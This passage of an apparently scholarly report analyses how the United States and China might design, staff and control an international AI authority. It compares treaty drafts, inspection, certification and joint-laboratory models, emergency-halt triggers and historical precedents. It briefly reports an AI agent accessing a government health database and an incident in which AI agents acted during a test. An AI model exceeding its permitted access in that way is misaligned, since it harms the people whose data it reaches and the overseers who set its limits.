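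The dialogue is also tied to the wider US-China relationship, which is less friendly. Bessent and He also lead the trade talks, so either government could hold up progress on AI to get something else it wants. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. It also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about this agreement, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed and exclusive groups, China News Service reported.

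### What the United States and China say they want

The two governments set out their views on September 23, 2026, at the first UN Security Council meeting focused on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France, which held the Council's presidency, organized it as a ministerial briefing. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarizes France's argument that AI concerns the Council because it makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. That day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

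Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His warning is consistent with the American vote against the Panel's members and with the bilateral channel, which creates no organization that could gain authority over time. The IAEA and the WHO both did more in later decades than many of their founders probably expected, so an American government that wants to avoid global rules has some reason to object even to a body that only publishes reports.

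China's ambassador took the opposite position at the Council. Basu notes that China's 2025 action plan for AI governance calls the UN the "main channel" for this work. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also lead a group of about 80 countries and UN bodies that promotes AI training and cooperation.

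China and the United States each prefer the setting in which they have more control. In the General Assembly, China can hope for a majority among developing countries, while the United States can lose by 117 votes to 2. In bilateral talks, nothing happens unless the United States agrees. The US preference is consistent with the country's decisions to stay in the IMF and leave the WHO. Ideology also matters, since the Trump administration distrusts international regulation generally and China has long argued that governments should be in charge of digital policy.

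The United States and China both have a veto in the Security Council, so each could accept a role for the Council without risking a decision against itself. France's argument that AI falls within the Council's mandate might matter more for smaller countries or armed groups, on which American and Chinese interests could coincide.

The American position on safety rules has softened slightly. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In November he favored minimum guardrails, but said the same day that he would not allow strong regulations that seek to "control and suppress" AI. China talks more about regulation. At the launch of the Shanghai organization, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. But these are mostly measures a government can take at home, and China's promise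 to avoid unnecessary constraints also covers its own companies.

The disagreement is therefore more about where governments should discuss AI than about how much power they should delegate. China wants more of the work to happen at the UN, but supporting a UN forum doesn't mean accepting UN inspectors in Chinese data centers. Neither government has publicly offered foreign inspectors such access, although some researchers and politicians have called for much stronger international bodies.

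## Proposals for an AI authority that could inspect or forbid

Researchers have proposed stronger AI bodies since at least 2023, and four designs cover most of the range. The first would certify national regulators but not visit companies. The second would inspect companies and data centers, much as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. The third is a joint laboratory that would do the most advanced AI work while governments banned it elsewhere. The fourth and strictest is a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid large training runs. That proposal includes a full treaty text, so its division of powers is the easiest to examine.

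### A treaty run by two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with today's methods would lead to human extinction. It proposes that governments ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Companies have already done runs large enough to fall under the ban. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times the upper limit.

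An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty. A technical body led by a director-general would sit below the council and serve as the secretariat. The council could act only by consensus, and either government could veto any decision of the technical body.

We can apply this rule to the earlier example, where 0 means no limits on training and 1 means a complete ban on the largest runs. Suppose the existing policy is 0.5. If the United States wants 0.7 and China wants 0.9, the technical body can tighten the policy as far as 0.9, which the United States finds no worse than 0.5. If they instead want 0.4 and 0.7, any change makes one of them worse off, and that government vetoes it. Rivalry between principals therefore restricts any agent that a single principal can veto, including the technical body.

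The director-general would still have some strong powers. The technical body could pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring showed worrying abilities. In an emergency, the director-general could immediately change the training limits or the boundaries of forbidden research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The text leaves open whether one government could veto the change within those 30 days, and whether the director-general could reissue it on day 31. Depending on the answers, the emergency power could amount to a brief suggestion or be enough to stop much of the world's AI training.

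For the most sensitive approvals, Scher and colleagues would require an American and a Chinese inspector instead of relying on a shared agent. Both inspectors would have to be at the training site and approve in writing each run between the two limits. The technical body would also have to pass everything it learned to both governments, unfiltered. These rules greatly narrow the information gap between the agent and its two main principals. But an inspector could refuse approval just to hurt a foreign competitor. The draft does not restrict the grounds for refusal, and a complaint would go to the council, where the inspector's own government has a veto.

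A deadlock between the two governments has different effects under different clauses. If they disagree about a training run, it cannot start. If they disagree about the limits, the old limits stay. If they disagree about a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, the visit does not happen, so each government could block visits to its own territory. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. In a council of two, that rule would let either country force an inspection of the other, which seems much closer to what the treaty needs.

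Appointments have a similar problem. Both governments must agree to appoint the director-general, who serves a four-year term that can be renewed once. Both must also agree to a recall, so the United States could not repeat alone what it did to José Bustani. But the draft has no rule for filling a vacancy if they cannot agree, so either could leave the post empty, as happened at the WTO's Appellate Body. It also has no rule for a year in which they fail to agree on a budget.

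Other countries could join but would have no vote. The United States and China could amend the treaty between themselves, while the rest could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its larger clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later seemed to be working toward superintelligence, any party could take "protective actions" against it, including sabotage and military strikes on data centers. Each country can formally take its authority back, as a principal must be able to do, but probably only the United States and China could do so safely.

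The council would review protective actions afterward, but a finding against the United States or China would need that country's consent. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear plants as a precedent. The precedent is awkward because the IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after those strikes.

### Certifying regulators

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization to which states would delegate much less power. Belfield (2025) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that this organization would monitor and certify jurisdictions, whereas an agency like the IAEA would monitor particular firms and facilities. The proposal is modeled partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which audits how well governments oversee aviation safety.

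Under this plan, certified countries would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries AI chips. The United States already uses market access this way in aviation. In 2021 its regulator downgraded Mexico's aviation authority, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until 2023.

The plan should be easier for governments to accept because no foreign official would need to see a company's models. But the certifiers would get most of their information from the national regulator, which works for the government they are assessing. They could confirm that the regulator has laws, staff and a budget without learning whether it had missed a dangerous model.

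The penalty also works best against small countries. If the organization withdrew certification from the United States, every other member would have to give up American AI products to enforce the decision. Many would probably look for reasons to restore it.

### Inspecting companies directly

Belfield favors an International AI Agency that could inspect firms and computing clusters itself and would also help countries share the benefits of AI. It could start small, as the IAEA did when its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Starting small makes it easier for governments to join, but a government that fears the agency will grow later might prefer a stronger body with fixed limits.

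The second task could conflict with the first, because staff who want to spread AI to more countries may be reluctant to accuse one of those countries of breaking the rules. This is the "antinomic delegation" that Gutner found at the World Bank, and neither vetoes nor better inspectors would remove the conflict.

Robinson proposed a similar agency in 2025. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the United Nations would convene it, and the United States and China would begin talks at once so that an initial agency could exist by 2028. The paper argues that a working design modeled on the IAEA must specify what the checks would certify, what would trigger closer scrutiny, and how the response to a violation would escalate. Each of these choices affects how much discretion the staff would have. If governments wrote the triggers into the treaty, inspectors would have fewer decisions to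 defend against charges of bias, but they would be slower to react to something the founders had not foreseen.

Other drafts would create broadly similar bodies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) lists an agency proposed by the campaign group PauseAI and a commission proposed by Tolga Bilge. It also includes Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would limit computing power for training worldwide.

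### A joint laboratory

Supporters of a joint laboratory often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a version in which the laboratory would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. They deliberately leave aside whether governments would accept a ban on everyone else and what legal rules would enforce it.

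The laboratory's staff would have a larger information advantage than any agent discussed so far, because they would build the systems the board had to judge. Slack would also be more dangerous, because the staff would control the most capable AI in the world, whereas a WHO official who exceeds the mandate can issue an unwelcome travel warning.

Belfield also proposes a US-led partnership between governments and companies, limited to US allies. Excluding China would probably make it easier for members to agree, but it would also mean the partnership could not reassure China. Scher and colleagues object to building superintelligence soon under any management, because nobody yet knows how to align it with human values. They would consider a globally monitored project only as one of several possible conditions for ending the halt.

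### The contracts side by side

The table compares the four designs as contracts. Only the first column contains rules written for an AI body. The others show the terms each body would have if it adopted the rules of the organization it most resembles, though its founders could change them.

| | US-China treaty | Certification body with ICAO's rules | Inspection agency with the IAEA's rules | Joint laboratory with CERN's rules |
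|---|---|---|---|---|
| What staff may do alone | Pause training runs and make 30-day emergency changes, subject to the unclear reach of the veto | Audit national regulators | Inspect and report, but not find a breach | Run the research program that members approved |
| How members vote | Consensus of the council | Majority of an elected council | Majority of the board on most questions | One vote each, usually by majority |
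| Who appoints the head | The council | The council | The board, with the full membership's approval | The members |
| Who pays | Council members | All members | All members, plus voluntary donors | All members, according to national income |
| Place of the United States and China | Sole initial council members, each with a veto | Council seats, but no veto | Board seats, but only voluntary inspections at home | Neither is a member of CERN |
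| How a country leaves | A year's notice, and it gives up its larger AI clusters | A year's notice | Three months' notice to leave the NPT | Notice to the organization |

The rules in the last three columns all come from bodies that deal with less contested subjects or exempt the strongest states. If a majority on a certification body's council could withdraw approval from American or Chinese regulators, both governments would probably demand rules closer to those in the first column before joining.

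Under all of the designs, AI companies would still have influence because they would be the main source of expert staff. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists industry capture among the risks for any such institution. A government veto does little to help if governments and inspectors all get their advice from the same firms.

### Instruments in place of inspectors' judgment

If states distrust human inspectors, they could rely on instruments for some decisions. Scher and colleagues list cameras, features built into the chips, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The technical body could also rerun some jobs to check that the operator described them truthfully.

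Some checks would be simple. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. If inspectors confirm that only slow cables connect the chips, they have little need to judge how the operator is using them. Counting chips also avoids arguments about the operator's intentions. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s, which are powerful Nvidia chips, outside the monitoring system. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the upper training limit.

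Rivals might accept a meter's reading more readily than the opinion of an inspector, who has a nationality and a career to protect. Fixed rules would also address Russia's complaint that IAEA staff could treat countries differently for political reasons. But the draft gives up part of this advantage by letting military and intelligence sites have more instruments and fewer foreign visits. Scher and colleagues admit that this different treatment might look unfair.

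People would still have to decide what an alarm means. Suppose instruments check 1,000 data centers every week, and each check has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm. That produces about 52 false alarms a year. If there is one real violation a year and the instruments have a 90 percent chance of detecting it, only about one alarm in 59 is real. The staff would have to choose which alarms to pursue, and governments could accuse them of bias.

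Fixed limits also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a task that needs 27 chips today would need one in three years. They therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods and let the technical body revise the limits over time. No instrument can measure whether a research project will improve medical diagnosis or AI in general, so staff would have to decide. A treaty that began with simple measurements would end up giving them a lot of discretion over science.

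The instruments are mostly unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on technical mechanisms "that do not yet exist at governance grade", such as reliable meters inside chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Under the draft treaty, the operator would have to switch the chips off if the technical body judged that existing checks could not give enough assurance. This may be the largest power in the treaty. The staff who decide whether the instruments are good enough would also lead their development.

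Remote controls would raise the question of defaults again. The draft allows for chips that the council could disable remotely, but the council needs consensus, so a government could block the shutdown of its own chips. Scher and colleagues also discuss chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a license. Either government could then shut down the other's chips by not renewing. That would protect strongly against cheating, but it would also be tempting to use in an unrelated dispute.

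### What the designs assume about political will

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the will to adopt their treaty. As of mid-2025, they thought neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development, but they expect this to change once leaders understand the danger. In terms of the earlier worked example, they are counting on a large rise in k, the loss each state expects from having no authority.

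*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on verification, because an agreement may be politically possible only if governments can tell whether others are complying. The two views are compatible, since a government that sees no danger will not stop however reliable the checks are, and a frightened one may still refuse if it cannot see what its rival is doing. A government that is undecided about the danger could fund work on verification now without committing to a halt.

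The draft's suggested path combines both. The United States and China would start with joint declarations and research on verification, then open secure channels and warn each other of large training runs. They would test chip monitoring before agreeing to binding limits. Their 2026 incident channel resembles one of the early steps, but the steps that would require inspectors are still far off.

Political will would also have to last. Scher and colleagues think the halt might need to continue for decades, through many changes of government. A later president who disliked the treaty could slowly disable the technical body without withdrawing, by blocking its budget and the appointment of its next director-general. The ban would then still be legally in force, but nobody could verify compliance.

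### The calls of 2026

Political leaders have recently asked for stronger oversight in much more general terms. In 2023, António Guterres expressed support for an AI body like the IAEA, as Miotti and Wasil note. At a summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, he called on governments to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists its proposed elements, which include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to develop the framework within a year.

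Guterres repeated the request at the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for "credible and independent oversight" and said that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI. But an overseer independent of companies could still take orders from governments. His request does not settle who would appoint the overseers, who would pay them, or whether the United States and China could overrule them.

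Other speakers in Barbados wanted controls that need no new agent. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that a country buying access to an AI model should be able to shut the model off in an emergency. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept security principles before selling in a market, a condition that resembles the trade penalty in the certification plan. Under Mottley's proposal, a small country could act without anyone's permission, but it could only stop the model's use at home, and the company could go on training a more dangerous one elsewhere.

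Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres, went further in September and called for governments to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons (Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026)). A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, said that the United States and China must agree on the technology's future, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She acknowledged that the Security Council was paralyzed but did not commit to changing which countries hold a veto.

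The comparison with nuclear weapons also leaves the question of control open, because copying the NPT's exemption for the strongest states would exempt the United States and China. A-Baki presumably favors a stricter body, but that body would need rules for inspecting those two countries, and the nuclear system has never had such rules.

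## How much discretion each task would receive

Governments would probably give the staff of an AI authority wide freedom to assess evidence, less to write standards or inspect companies, and very little to stop training runs or punish anyone. The ratings below are inferences from the organizations described so far. They cover only the discretion a treaty would leave to the staff, so a power reserved for the board is rated low even if it is a major one.

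| Task | Value of outside expertise or neutrality | Conflict among states | Cost of an error | Ease of checking the staff | Closest precedent | Likely discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | High | Medium | Low | Medium | UN scientific panel on AI | High |
| Writing technical standards | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | ICAO | Medium |
| Inspecting | High | High | High | Low | IAEA | Medium at declared sites, low elsewhere |
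| Approving or halting training runs | Medium | High | High | Low | International Seabed Authority | Low |
| Imposing penalties | Low | High | High | High | UN Security Council | Low |

### Reasons for the ratings

A scientific report can embarrass a government but cannot force it to act, and other scientists can dispute a bad report. In June 2026 the UN panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" (UNRIC, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*), but no government had to act on the warning.

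Technical standards have more effect, because the choice of test can decide whose model passes. In aviation, specialists do most of the drafting and ICAO's council adopts the standards by a two-thirds vote. A majority of member states can still reject a standard, and a country that does not follow one can say so and remain a member. An AI authority's staff might get similar freedom to draft standards, as long as governments could opt out.

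IAEA inspectors decide how to measure uranium, while the Board decides whether a country has broken its obligations. AI inspectors could expect similar freedom at data centers a government had declared. Choosing a new site to inspect is more sensitive. FDD (2021) points out that the OPCW's director-general cannot ask, on the organization's own authority, to investigate a suspicious site in a member state.

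*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. But IAEA staff cannot order a nuclear plant to shut down. The International Seabed Authority comes closer to having that kind of power, because its council can suspend a company's work in the deep sea to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. However, the seabed it oversees belongs to no country, while every large data center is on some government's territory.

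Penalties are easy to check, since everyone can see them, but states have little need for an expert to choose them. They would rather decide for themselves how hard to punish an ally or a rival. A treaty could make some penalties automatic, leaving the staff no discretion over them.

### What the counts of delegation show

*The International Authority Database* (Zürn, Tokhi and Binder, 2021) scores 34 international organizations on seven functions. It rates how far each organization can act without every member's consent (autonomy) and how far its decisions bind members (bindingness). The authority score is the square root of the product of the two ratings. A body with an autonomy of 0.9 and a bindingness of 0.1 therefore scores 0.3, and one whose decisions bind no one scores 0.

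The averages were 0.32 for making rules, 0.27 for generating knowledge, 0.17 for enforcement and 0.14 for monitoring. The security organizations all fell in the lowest quarter for overall authority, but there were only three and none resembles the IAEA.

The low scores for monitoring and enforcement fit the table above, but making rules scores higher than generating knowledge, which does not seem to fit. This is probably because Zürn and colleagues count a board that decides by majority as partly autonomous, even though its members are governments and the staff may have no say in the rules the board makes.

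*Protecting Sovereignty, Protecting the Planet* (Green and Colgan 2013) examines a century of environmental agreements and finds that states tend to delegate monitoring and implementation but rarely rule making or enforcement. The two studies disagree about monitoring partly because they measure different things. States may often have an outside body monitor them but give it little power to investigate.

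Like Koremenos, Green and Colgan also found that states with more varied preferences were more likely to delegate. Conflict among states can make a neutral monitor more valuable, but it can also make each state more anxious to restrict that monitor. Both effects are strong for inspection, which makes it the hardest of the five tasks to rate.

### What is different about AI

Many countries have nuclear engineers who can judge the IAEA's work, but far fewer have people who can judge a test of an advanced AI model. Most members of an AI authority would therefore have to trust its staff or ask the United States or China for a second opinion. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem, so their second opinions would often conflict.

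In the first section's calculation, the best amount of discretion grows with the principal's need for the agent's knowledge. The United States needs an inspector to learn about Chinese models but can already find out a good deal about American ones, and the reverse is true for China. Each would therefore like inspectors to have wide discretion in the other country and little at home. A treaty that treats them equally will probably give inspectors only as much discretion as both countries would tolerate at home.

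The people best able to check the inspectors work for AI companies. Rival companies might help, since each has the skill to find another's mistakes. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. But both companies are American, so China is unlikely to accept either one's word about the other.

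In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The convention still has no inspectors. AI data centers may hold military secrets as well as commercial ones, and Scher and colleagues note that it might be preferable under some agreements to treat them as military facilities.

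Inspectors cannot avoid these secrets by testing only the models that companies offer to the public. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that such tests would miss private uses, such as cyberattacks or unsafe research. It describes more than 20 ways to check large-scale AI work, grouped into six layers that can each cover the whole task in a different way. Many of these methods still need research.

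Governments might also try hard to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state could spend billions of dollars to evade checks, and suggests making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. Inspectors facing such an opponent would need the discretion to vary their methods and arrive unexpectedly, which a government with secrets has good reason to refuse.

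### Acting before the board can meet

An AI incident could cause damage within hours or days, before a board of governments could agree on a response. States can deal with this by authorizing the staff in advance to act immediately and justify their actions afterward. But one country may bear the losses from a halt that protects everyone.

Suppose an alarm suggests that a training run in the United States has gone dangerously wrong, and the board needs ten days to decide what to do. If the danger is real, the world loses 100 units if the run continues during those ten days, but only 10 if it is halted immediately. If the alarm is false, the United States loses 5 units from the halt. Halting immediately is better for the world if at least one alarm in 19 is real. But if the United States would suffer only 40 percent of the damage and all of the loss from false alarms, halting immediately is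 better for it only if about one alarm in eight or more is real.

Multiplying all these losses by ten would not change either threshold, so high stakes alone don't make emergency power a bad idea. But governments don't weigh losses in proportion to their size. A government might accept a few needless halts that each delay a company by a week, but refuse to grant any power that could make it lose its lead over a rival.

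In the previous section's example of instruments checking 1,000 data centers, only about one alarm in 59 was real. On the figures here, neither the United States nor the world as a whole should want a halt based on such an alarm alone. The alarm should lead to a visit or a second test, and to a halt only if that check also finds something wrong.

Governments have granted several emergency powers in advance:

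| Power | What sets it off | What follows | How governments can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency's oil sharing, under its 1974 treaty | The secretariat finds that members' oil supplies have fallen by 7 percent | Members must cut demand and share oil | A special majority can vote within days not to start |
| OPCW challenge inspection | A member's request | Inspectors visit the suspected site | Three-quarters of the council can stop it within 12 hours |
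| Seabed Authority's temporary measures | An incident that threatens serious harm to the marine environment | The secretary-general takes immediate steps | They end within 90 days, or sooner if the council decides |
| WHO emergency | The director-general's judgment, after consulting experts and the affected state | Recommendations | Governments need not follow them |

Governments seem to accept a loose trigger, like the WHO's, when the action that follows is weak or brief. The oil treaty, which requires members to take expensive action, uses a numerical trigger.

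*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes several triggers for closer scrutiny of AI work: training runs above an agreed limit, missed reports, computing patterns that do not match what the operator declared, and credible reports of violations from third parties. Anyone can check whether a report arrived on time. The last two triggers leave much more discretion, because someone has to decide what counts as a mismatch or a credible report.

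Tightly defined triggers can miss dangers that the founders did not foresee. A limit on computing power would probably have missed the Hugging Face break-in, where the problem was what AI agents did during a test. An open-ended power could cover such a case, but it would also let the staff halt a company's work on a suspicion that nobody outside could assess. A company forced to stop for a month may never recover the lost time.

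The United States and China seem unlikely to accept more than a short pause at a particular site, on a trigger they have defined, with the operator required to preserve its records. Keeping the pause short limits the harm if it was ordered by mistake. But if the pause can end before the board meets, the company's government can get the run restarted just by delaying the meeting. Outside these triggers, the staff could still warn governments freely, as the WHO did during SARS.

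Granting a power in advance does not guarantee that anyone will use it. The council's July agenda included a report on the staff's readiness for a challenge inspection (OPCW, 2025), but by then no member had ever requested one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in 2018 instead of bombing Syria. A government may avoid requesting an inspection because it fears that inspectors will find nothing, or that it will face a request in return.

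### Why reluctant staff can gain discretion

According to the ally principle, states give less freedom to staff who disagree with them. The main exception concerns the design of new organizations. Tana Johnson and Johannes Urpelainen describe it in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, the study of the UN's AIDS program mentioned in the first section.

In their model, a state wants to replace an unsatisfactory status quo. It can design a new organization alone or ask the staff of an existing one for help. The staff know more about what works, but helping takes effort and may shrink their own mandate. If they make no effort, the status quo continues. The state can therefore reward their help with discretion, letting them shape the new body to suit themselves.

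Suppose, as in the first section's calculation, that R is 3, the state wants 0, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and what it wants. Suppose also that the status quo is 5 and that helping adds 8 to the staff's loss. If the staff want 1, the state's best limit is 2, and the staff are willing to help.

If the staff want 2, the best limit would ordinarily be 1. But under that limit they would rather keep the status quo than do the work, so the state has to raise the limit to about 2.4. Its average loss is then about 2.7, slightly less than the 3 it would lose by designing the organization alone. The staff therefore gain discretion even though their preferences are now further from the state's. If they wanted 2.1, the state would have to give them so much discretion that it would do better without their help.

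This happens only if the staff want less change than the state does and helping is a burden for them. Staff who want more change than the state does are eager to take part, so the state does not need to offer them anything extra.

Johnson and Urpelainen compare three cases. In one, donor governments in the 1990s threatened to cut the funding of six UN agencies that opposed a joint AIDS program. The threat failed because the donors needed the agencies' knowledge and local contacts, so they let the agencies design the program. Each agency got a permanent seat on the program's board, while governments shared 22 rotating seats.

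An international organisation's staff may help to create a new agency when they lose little by it, as happened with the International Energy Agency. During the 1973 oil embargo, France and Britain blocked the release of a stockpile that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) administered. The OECD's staff then willingly helped to design the new agency, since it would not take work away from them, and won the right for their secretary-general to nominate its head.

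Staff of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) wanted stricter rules on Caribbean pollution than the United States did. The United States supplied about a third of UNEP's $40 million budget, and the Reagan administration cut that contribution. The staff kept working on the agreement but had less influence, and the final convention left out the specific targets they wanted.

Johnson and Urpelainen also examined 180 randomly chosen organizations and found that staff from existing bodies had helped found about 65 percent of them. States acting alone had created 64 percent of the least technical organizations but only 23 percent of the most technical ones. Staff had substantial discretion in designing 3 percent of the least technical organizations and 21 percent of the most technical ones.

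These figures support the claim that states seek help when they need expertise, but they do not show that staff gain more freedom by opposing the states' wishes, because the data do not measure what the staff wanted. The evidence for that more surprising claim comes mainly from the AIDS program.

### Could UN staff design an AI authority?

UN staff know how to recruit an international workforce, run a budget and negotiate legal immunities. They have also been proposing designs for some time. According to the United Nations, a UN advisory body recommended creating a small AI office at the UN and an exchange for technical standards in 2024.

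But UN staff do not fit the exception well. Guterres wants much stronger international oversight than the United States does, which puts the UN secretariat in roughly UNEP's position. The secretariat also has little of the scarce expertise in how advanced models behave and how to inspect them. Johnson and Urpelainen say their model does not apply if opponents can block a new organization, and either the United States or China could make an AI authority nearly useless by staying out.

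The two governments have another reason to limit the role of UN staff in the design. In Duck of Minerva's *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, Johnson reports that organizations designed with the help of international staff are less likely to give states vetoes and other formal controls, which Washington and Beijing would probably insist on. Officials from the IAEA or the OPCW might get a larger role, because they know how inspections work and would lose little to a new AI body. Their position would resemble that of the OECD's staff in 1974.

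AI companies fit the exception better than any of these officials. They have knowledge that governments need, many of them want less regulation than a strict treaty would bring, and helping to design such a treaty could cost them a great deal. Governments might therefore have to let them shape the rules to get their cooperation. In September 2026, President Trump and a group of executives reached an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). This looks like such a bargain, although Trump's general dislike of regulation could explain it equally well.

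### What a severe incident would change

The low ratings for halts and penalties depend on governments remaining roughly as worried about AI as they are now. The best argument against the estimates above is that an AI accident that killed thousands of people might persuade governments to accept powers that seem impossible today.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the lenient state wants a policy of 0.2 and the strict state wants 0.8, and that each loses 0.2 without an authority. No policy is acceptable to both. If an accident raises that loss to 0.4, both would accept any policy from 0.4 to 0.6. But the accident might also move their preferences further apart. If the strict state now wants a complete ban, at 1, and the lenient state moves to 0.1 because it wants better AI for its own defense, there is again no policy that both would accept.

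Past crises have produced new institutions more reliably than strong ones. The International Energy Agency is the most encouraging case. Governments founded it about a year after the oil embargo began and gave it a real emergency power with an automatic trigger. But its founders were mostly American allies, and France disagreed and stayed out until 1992. In several later crises, members released oil by joint decision instead of using the trigger.

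After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, governments agreed within five months on a treaty that requires early warning of such accidents. A 1994 treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, and it gives no one the power to close a dangerous reactor.

Rival states agreed to even less after Hiroshima. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could veto punishments for violations. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was in place. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened 11 years later with far weaker powers, and its standard inspection agreement took another 13 years or more.

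Governments sometimes respond to a danger by giving themselves new duties instead of creating a stronger agent. In 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every member state to pass laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Zürn and colleagues cite this as an example of the Council's authority. But the Council left the work to national governments, and the main targets were terrorists and smugglers, whom the permanent members all opposed.

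These are a few well-known cases, so they cannot show how often a crisis results in a large grant of power. They suggest that a severe AI incident would quickly lead to a duty to report accidents, and perhaps to wider inspections and short emergency halts. The United States and China would be much less likely to let the staff punish them. They might agree to penalties for smaller countries or private groups, especially if one of them had caused the accident.

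## How rival states could keep control of an AI authority

The United States and China would probably control an AI authority more by watching each other inside it and keeping the option to leave than by voting on its decisions. Voting rules would still matter, especially for an order to halt a training run. A control that reassures one bloc often gives the other a new reason for distrust, so this section begins with how controls have worked among less hostile members.

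### Two paths to slack

Heldt and colleagues compared sixteen UN institutions using reports by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews the management of UN bodies. Slack is hard to observe, so they inferred it from how member states reacted. They looked for four reactions: hiring an outside evaluator, setting up a monitoring committee, cutting the budget and cutting staff. An institution scored 1 for three or more of these reactions, 0.7 for two, 0.3 for one and 0 for none.

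They then looked for combinations of features that regularly went with slack. They counted the World Tourism Organization twice, before and after a reorganization, which made 17 cases. Eleven showed slack, and nine of those fit at least one of two patterns:

1. The staffing rules favored the secretariat, and outsiders such as companies and nongovernmental organizations had wide access to it. The WHO and the International Labour Organization (ILO) fit this pattern.
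2. The staffing rules favored the secretariat, many units inside it shared authority, and its mandate was vague. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, is an example.

Staffing rules favor the secretariat when it can hire, promote and keep people with little involvement from member states, because its employees then owe their careers to the organization. Outsiders can also help the secretariat bypass governments, as they did for the WHO during SARS. Where many units share authority, the head of the organization can blame one of them when something goes wrong.

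An AI authority could hardly avoid wide outside access, because it would need the expertise of AI companies. If the first pattern holds, member states would have to prevent slack mainly through staffing rules. Contract length may matter too. The secretariat of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has strong control over hiring, but the study found little slack there. Heldt and colleagues attribute this partly to short contracts, which cause high turnover.

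Control over staffing isn't always enough, though. At the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, donors fund even some key posts with earmarked money, yet the study still found strong signs of slack. The office was formed in 1997 by merging a drug agency and a crime agency, but it kept two governing commissions with separate budgets, so each half could blame the other.

Measuring slack by members' reactions can miss serious slack, because a divided board may not react to it, as already seen with SARS. It can also count one member's anger as slack. Heldt and colleagues give the second American withdrawal from UNESCO, announced in 2017, as an example, because the United States saw the admission of Palestine in 2011 as slippage. But other member states had voted for the admission, so the staff had hardly defied their collective principal.

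### Does more control mean less slack?

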